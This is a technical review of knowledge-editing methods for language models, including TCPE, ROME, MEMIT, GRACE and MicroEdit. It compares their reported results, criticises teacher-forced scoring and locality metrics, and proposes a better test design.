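The last key does worse because TCPE, like NMKE, deletes changes that partly cancelled others and doesn't adjust the changes that remain. Masking is therefore only guaranteed to protect keys that share no active features with the edited key.

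A cutoff above zero makes the edit inexact. In this example, a cutoff of 1 would leave only the first feature in S, and the edit would install 1.0/1.2, or 83%, of the residual.

### Do different errors use different features?

Xue and colleagues used TCPE to correct mistakes in translating programs from Java to D, a less common programming language. One frequent mistake was to assign the length of a string, which D stores as a large unsigned integer, to an ordinary integer without converting it. Their main text reports 57 active features out of 16,384 (0.35%) for this correction, but an appendix lists 30 for it and 57 for a different error, involving array syntax. Both counts are a far smaller share than in an ordinary MLP, where about half of the neurons are active.

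The most active features for the string error responded to text such as "str", "string" and ".length". In a blind test of 50 random transcoder features and 50 random MLP neurons from the model itself, the researchers judged 33 of the features interpretable but only 4 of the neurons.

In an appendix, Xue and colleagues measured how much different types of error overlap in the units they activate. They took eight types, with five corrections for each, and collected all the units that each type activated. They then divided the number of distinct units across all eight types by the sum of the eight separate counts. The result would be 1 if no two types shared a unit and 0.125 if all of them activated the same units.

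| Layer | Units | Average active per correction | Measured ratio | Ratio expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | 11,008 | 5,514 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Transcoder | 16,384 | 117 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The last column, which isn't from the paper, shows roughly what the ratio would be if each type of error activated the same number of units, but chosen at random. The MLP's overlap is about what chance would produce, because each type of error activates most of the layer. The transcoder's errors share far fewer units, but still many more than chance would produce.

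Some of those shared features probably respond to Java or D code in general. When TCPE corrected four types of error together, the corrections activated 147 different features, five of which were active for all four types. These five are the most likely source of interference, because masking can't protect one correction from another when both use the same feature.

### How much did TCPE improve the translations?

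The test set contains 600 Java functions, each with ten tests that the D translation has to pass. Xue and colleagues edited the model to correct the four most common types of compilation error, which caused about 58% of the compilation failures.

| Method | Target errors fixed | Working translations broken | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 7.1% | 22.3% | 57.5% | 47.2% |
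| ROME | 29.8% | 16.2% | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| FiNE | 29.1% | 13.6% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| LoRA | 29.1% | 10.4% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| Corrected examples in the prompt | 12.1% | 2.6% | 57.5% | 61.3% |
| TCPE, 11,008 features | 30.6% | 6.1% | 57.8% | 63.0% |
| TCPE, 16,384 features | 32.9% | 6.9% | 58.3% | 64.0% |
| TCPE, 32,768 features | 31.7% | 5.7% | 58.2% | 64.0% |

Replacing the MLP with a transcoder of 16,384 features raised accuracy from 57.5% to 58.3% before any edits, so TCPE's edits account for 5.7 of the 6.5 points gained. They fixed 46 of the 140 translations with a target error and broke 24 of the 350 that had worked. ROME fixed almost as many in the original model, 42 of 141, but broke 56 of 345, so TCPE's main advantage was that it broke fewer working translations.

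With 16,384 features, TCPE reached 64.0% accuracy when it updated only features with activations above 0.1, and 61.8% when it updated all active features. Xue and colleagues compared eight activation cutoffs on the same 600 functions, so the best result, 64.0%, probably overstates the benefit somewhat. All eight still gave at least 61.5%.

They also updated only the inactive features, which fixed almost no errors. This follows from the formula, because if k\*_j is zero for every updated feature, the output for k\* can't change, no matter what those features represent. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that such features carry little of the relevant knowledge.

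The same experiment is more useful as evidence about side effects. It applied just the part of ROME's update that the mask normally removes, and these 16,237 changes, which the edit didn't need, broke only 2 of the 350 working translations. Leaving them in would therefore probably have done little harm, which is evidence against overshooting as the main cause of ROME's damage here.

The improvement over ROME must then come mostly from something else. The transcoder's sparse keys are a good candidate, because two keys that share few active features usually have a small overlap. TCPE also stops its search for the new value early, which Gupta and colleagues found reduces the damage from editing. The ROME baseline used its original settings. TCPE has not been compared with ROME's full update on the same transcoder with the same early stopping.

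Xue and colleagues also tested the edited models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. TCPE left accuracy unchanged at 29.3%, while ROME lowered it from 28.7% to 26.8%, a difference of three problems.

### Does the method work for facts?

An appendix applies TCPE to ZsRE and CounterFact, using Llama-2-7b with a transcoder in layer 19. The cutoff was almost zero, so the masked edits were nearly exact, and each changed 30 to 50 features. The scores are for edited prompts, paraphrases and unrelated prompts. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that uses only the MLP's part of the hidden state.

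| Editor | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| TCPE | 97.8 / 50.1 / 70.9 | 99.5 / 49.1 / 62.5 |
| PMET | 96.9 / 57.3 / 64.6 | 99.1 / 51.8 / 58.7 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 / 55.9 / 46.1 | 99.2 / 63.1 / 43.3 |
| ROME | 97.7 / 56.5 / 49.7 | 99.5 / 59.7 / 46.9 |

TCPE preserved more unrelated answers than any of the others but did worst on paraphrases. Both results make sense if different prompts activate different features, because neighboring prompts and paraphrases would then both receive less of the edit.

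Xue and colleagues attribute ROME's poor locality to polysemantic neurons. The results are consistent with this, but TCPE and ROME also differed in their search settings. Editing features did not isolate the facts either, since TCPE changed more than a third of the answers to CounterFact's unrelated prompts even though each edit touched at most 0.3% of the features.

These tests provide little evidence about lifelong editing. The Java experiment involved only four types of error, and Xue and colleagues say they haven't examined repeated or large-scale edits. They present TCPE as a tool for understanding how editing works, not as a practical way to update large numbers of facts. At 30 to 50 features per fact, 1,000 facts would require 30,000 to 50,000 selections from 16,384 features, and TCPE has no mechanism to stop unrelated questions from using the features that many edits have changed.

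## Do the usual scores show that a model has kept its knowledge?

Scores for reliability, generalization and locality depend on how the tester gets an answer from the model. Many editing papers use teacher forcing. For each token in the correct answer, the tester gives the model the question and the correct tokens before it, then checks whether the model predicts that token. The score is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly.

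In this example, an edit makes Bethlehem Steel the builder of USS Leedstown, and each word of the answer is assumed to be one token. Later edits undo the change, so the model outputs "Newport News" again.

| Input | Model's next token | Correct token | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Newport | Bethlehem | 0 |
| The question, then "Bethlehem" | Steel | Steel | 1 |

The score is 50%, even though the model answers the question with the wrong company. The model can get the second token right as long as it has learned that "Steel" often follows "Bethlehem".

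Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that such a score reveals little about what a model knows. They had an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 of ZsRE's unrelated questions freely, and used a second language model to compare its answers with the dataset's. Only 33% matched. Yet under teacher forcing, the model scored similarly on the questions it knew (40.6%) and those it didn't (37.6%).

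Teacher forcing inflates scores only through this partial credit. If a model predicts every token of an answer correctly, it will also write that answer freely, as long as the prompt is the same and it always picks its most likely token. How much the score is inflated depends on the length of the answers. If every answer had three tokens, a score of 0.87 could mean that anywhere from 61% to 87% of the answers were completely right.

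### Which kind of score do MicroEdit and SCAN report?

That 0.87 is MicroEdit's reliability after 1,000 edits. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the model wrote its answers freely. Their formulas count each whole answer as either right or wrong, and the paper defines edits as facts that the original model gets wrong. The unedited models should then score about zero, but the paper lists 0.27 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.36 for Mistral-7B.

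Partial credit would explain this. Liu and colleagues found that the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 38.6% on ZsRE's unrelated questions with partial credit and 0.2% when every token had to match. MicroEdit's scores therefore very likely include partial credit, probably from teacher forcing, though free generation cut off at the length of the correct answer could produce similar numbers.

It is less certain that the SCAN tests used token-level scoring, which gives credit for partly correct answers, but their results are consistent with it. GRACE's edits hardly carry over to new wording, yet in these tests GRACE scored 24% to 27% on ZsRE paraphrases and at most 1% on CounterFact's. Partial credit could explain the difference, because CounterFact's answers are often a single token, which leaves little room for it.

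### What happens when the model writes its own answer?

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual test with a more realistic one. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 facts from three question-answering datasets, and edited facts that the models had originally got wrong. In the realistic test, the prompt includes instructions, the model writes freely until it stops by itself, and another language model judges the answer.

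After single edits, average reliability on QAEdit fell from 96% in the usual test to 39% in the realistic one. It also fell to 44% on ZsRE and 56% on CounterFact, so the new dataset, QAEdit, wasn't the main cause of the drop.

They then changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit facts and Llama-3-8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

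| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For most editors, the largest drop in score came from letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with repetition or false statements. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. That response is bad, but it doesn't show that the model lost the fact. Llama-3-8B isn't tuned to answer questions, so it may also keep going after the answer when it hasn't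 been edited.

Yang and colleagues mainly blame this extra text for the poor results of GRACE and WISE. That explanation fits WISE, but GRACE's score had collapsed before the last step. Adding instructions changes the activation that GRACE compares with its stored keys, so the edit probably never took effect. Instructions could affect MicroEdit's switch similarly.

The results were much worse after 1,000 single edits in a row. These are the scores on Llama-3-8B:

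| Editor | Reliability, usual test | Reliability, realistic test | Locality, usual test | Locality, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 92.5 | 22.9 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 36.8 | 2.2 | 100 | 100 |
| WISE | 52.6 | 7.2 | 74.3 | 10.4 |

Across three models, reliability in the realistic test averaged 9.3%. The paper describes this as the average without FT-M, but the figure includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%.

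The study didn't test AlphaEdit, but *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* did, using 1,000 edits from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts with questions about their consequences. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit's reliability was 91% with teacher forcing and 60% with free generation. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 99% and 20%.

Partial credit can't explain all of the second gap. A teacher-forced score of 98.6% means that at most 7% of answers contain a mistake, even if every answer has five tokens. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the prompt, the stopping rule or the way the test matches answers. AlphaEdit also scored higher on paraphrases (39%) than on the edited prompts themselves, which would be odd if the model had simply lost the edits. The edited prompts were unfinished sentences and the paraphrases were questions, so the format may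 have affected the scores.

### Can locality miss large changes?

Liu and colleagues tested this by varying how strongly MEMIT protects old outputs. They added 2,000 ZsRE facts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one update. On unrelated questions, they then measured teacher-forced accuracy against the dataset's answers and how often the model's most likely first token stayed the same.

| Weight on old outputs | Teacher-forced accuracy | Same first token |
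|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

Accuracy rose slightly after editing, even when the first token changed on more than two-thirds of the questions. Two methods can also rank differently depending on the score. AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on accuracy (45.3 vs. 43.3) but preserved fewer first tokens (32.6% vs. 46.0%).

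The first-token score also gave more consistent rankings across datasets. Its rankings of ten editors on ZsRE and CounterFact had a correlation of 0.97, while the average correlation for the usual accuracy scores was 0.10.

However, an edited model that gives a different first token hasn't necessarily lost the fact. It may have learned to start its answer with a name instead of "The". The first-token score is better at detecting change, but only judging the full answer can show whether the change did any harm.

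### Which facts does locality leave out?

ZsRE's unrelated questions and CounterFact's neighboring prompts are about subjects other than the one edited. Editing the university Watts Humphrey attended could therefore corrupt the model's answers about his birthplace and employer without lowering the locality score. This risk is real because Yona and colleagues found single neurons that affect much of a model's knowledge about a person.

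Locality also leaves out facts that should change with the edit, and portability tests cover some of these. The preference-optimization paper uses two such tests on MQuAKE. One uses multi-hop questions, which combine the edited fact with another. The other uses a multiple-choice question about the edited fact, with the options being the old answer, the new answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain".

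The paper's own editor, GLIME, trains the MLP weights in layers 4 to 8 on three losses at once:

L = L_edit + L_pref + 0.1 · L_replay

L_edit teaches the new fact, and L_replay repeats a few earlier edits. L_pref uses prompts u that have nothing to do with the edits, each with a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻:

L_pref = −log σ(log p(y⁺ | u) − log p(y⁻ | u))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model prefers the better response more strongly, and minimizing it is meant to keep the model's general behavior intact. GLIME also removes the part of each gradient that lies along directions important to earlier edits.

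The next table shows scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits, with free generation for the edited prompts and paraphrases:

| Editor | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Multiple choice | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 3.5 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| WISE | 19.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 51.4 | 43.4 | 7.9 |
| GLIME | 83.0 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 18.4 |
| GLIME without L_pref | 82.6 | 74.5 | 1.4 | 11.2 |

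The last row shows that a model can do well on edited prompts and paraphrases but almost never choose the new answer in a multiple-choice question. The paper concludes that preference training makes edited knowledge more usable.

The evidence is mixed. Guessing would score 25%, so a model at 1.4% must either be consistently choosing wrong options or failing to give a valid choice. Without L_pref and replay, the score was 31.3%. Repeating short answers may have damaged the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions, and preference training may have restored it. Asking the same questions about unedited facts would show whether the format was the problem. Even with preference training, GLIME answered fewer than one in five multi-hop questions correctly.

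Multiple-choice questions would also be a useful test for MicroEdit. Its switch might not detect an edited fact in that format, and the model would then give its old answer.

### Do the earliest edits survive?

An average over all edits can hide the loss of the oldest ones. Wang and colleagues found this loss in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in the HiEdit tests. The scores below average the results for edited questions and paraphrases after 8,000 single ZsRE edits.

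| Model | Editor | All edits | Earliest edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 36.2 | 38.3 |
| | RLEdit | 80.5 | 70.7 |
| | HiEdit | 81.0 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 32.3 | 32.4 |
| | RLEdit | 67.5 | 57.7 |
| | HiEdit | 80.3 | 68.7 |

The earliest edits scored 6 to 12 points below the overall average in every case. The gap between the earliest and latest edits is probably larger, because the average includes both. HiEdit narrowed the gap on Llama-3-8B but not on Gemma-2-9B.

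Yang and colleagues tracked the loss of earlier edits more closely by using MEMIT to add 100 QAEdit facts to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20. The first batch scored well initially, but its score fell sharply with each new batch. Later batches also scored lower from the start, so the model was both forgetting old edits and learning new ones less well.

### Which benchmarks reveal a loss of general ability?

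The preference-optimization paper also shows that the measured loss depends on the benchmark. After 1,000 edits with WISE, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored almost the same as before on the multiple-choice benchmarks Winogrande (73.8%, down from 74.8%) and ARC (77.8%, down from 80.2%). But its score fell from 50.3% to 12.9% on SQuADv2, which tests reading comprehension, and from 53.2% to 20.9% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

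WISE leaves the original weights unchanged, so its switch must have sent many of these prompts through the edited copy. The same could happen with MicroEdit, whose perfect locality score comes from short ZsRE questions. Testing MicroEdit on MMLU alone might miss any damage, because MMLU is also multiple-choice.

### Why do published baselines disagree?

The same editor can get very different scores in different papers. Wang et al. and Yu et al. both tested existing editors on ZsRE with LLaMA-3-8B. Each table cell gives reliability and locality.

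| Editor | Edits | MicroEdit paper | LadderEdit paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 100 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,000 | 0.62 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.01 |
| GRACE | 1,000 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 1,000 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 1.00 |

After 100 edits, MEMIT's average across the three scores is 0.78 in one paper and 0.02 in the other, even though both papers use the same dataset and model.

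The scoring method probably doesn't explain it either. A stricter test could lower reliability, but Yu and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated predictions that stay the same. A locality of 0.01 means almost all of them changed, so the model had really broken down.

Batch size is a more plausible cause. MEMIT works much better when it adds many facts at once. Liu and colleagues got 92.3% on edited questions after adding 2,000 ZsRE facts in one update. But the MicroEdit paper gives a batch size of 1, and a single update also wouldn't fit that paper's other MEMIT results, which are zero after 1,000 edits on LLaMA-3-8B and average 0.02 after 100 edits on Mistral-7B. The LadderEdit paper doesn't give MEMIT's batch size.

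The model most likely collapsed at different points in the two sequences. In both papers, it had collapsed by 1,000 edits. Since a model can break down quite suddenly, a different order of facts or a different weight on old outputs could move the collapse from after the hundredth edit to before it. The published details aren't enough to tell which of these differed.

How much a new editor seems to improve on MEMIT depends on which paper's MEMIT score is used. MicroEdit averages 0.86 after 100 edits, which is 0.08 above the MEMIT score in the MicroEdit paper but would be 0.84 above the one in the LadderEdit paper.

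Reported scores for GRACE disagree in a different way. Its design should make edited prompts work almost every time, and its reliability is 0.90 and 1.00 in the table. But after long sequences of edits on similar models, its teacher-forced score was only 0.37 in the Mirage study and 0.38 on ZsRE in the preference-optimization paper. An unedited model scores about the same on ZsRE, so the edits apparently had little or no effect. Both studies used the EasyEdit software library, whose settings or handling of sequential edits may be responsible.

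### How could a test separate features from routing?

MicroEdit combines a switch, which routes questions, with sparse features, which should keep the edits apart. To test them separately, researchers could put three modules behind the same switch, each with the same number of trainable weights:

- a trained SAE
- a sparse network with random features and the same number active at a time
- a dense network in which every unit can be active

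Each module would add only the change its edits make, so that reconstruction errors don't affect the comparison. The switch would have to be independent of the module, for example by comparing activations from an earlier layer. MicroEdit's own switch wouldn't be suitable because it depends on how well the SAE reconstructs the input.

With the switch on, all three modules should have similar locality because most unrelated questions never reach them, so the number of early edits that survive would be more informative. With the switch off, every question would pass through the module, and changes to unrelated answers would show how well it separates facts. If the trained SAE did no better than the random sparse network, sparsity would be enough and the meaning of the features wouldn't matter. If all three modules did equally well in both conditions, the case for sparse features would be weak.

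The control questions should be close enough to the edits to cause problems. For the Humphrey edit, they could include these:

| Question | Correct result after the edit |
|---|---|
| In which state did Watts Humphrey go to university? | Changes to Michigan |
| Where was Watts Humphrey born? | Stays the same |
| What university did Alan Turing attend? | Stays the same |
| What company built USS Leedstown? (edited earlier) | Keeps its edited answer |

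A test of facts that should stay the same should use only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in its own words. In ZsRE, that would probably exclude about two-thirds of the unrelated questions. The model should write every answer freely, both with and without instructions before the question. A judge should assess factual errors separately from repetition.

Researchers could run the full test before editing and after 100, 1,000 and 5,000 edits. Each time, they would score the first 100 and the latest 100 edits separately and use both written-answer and multiple-choice benchmarks. They should also record how many benchmark prompts take the edited path. Repeating the sequence with the facts in different orders would show how much the results depend on when a model happens to collapse.
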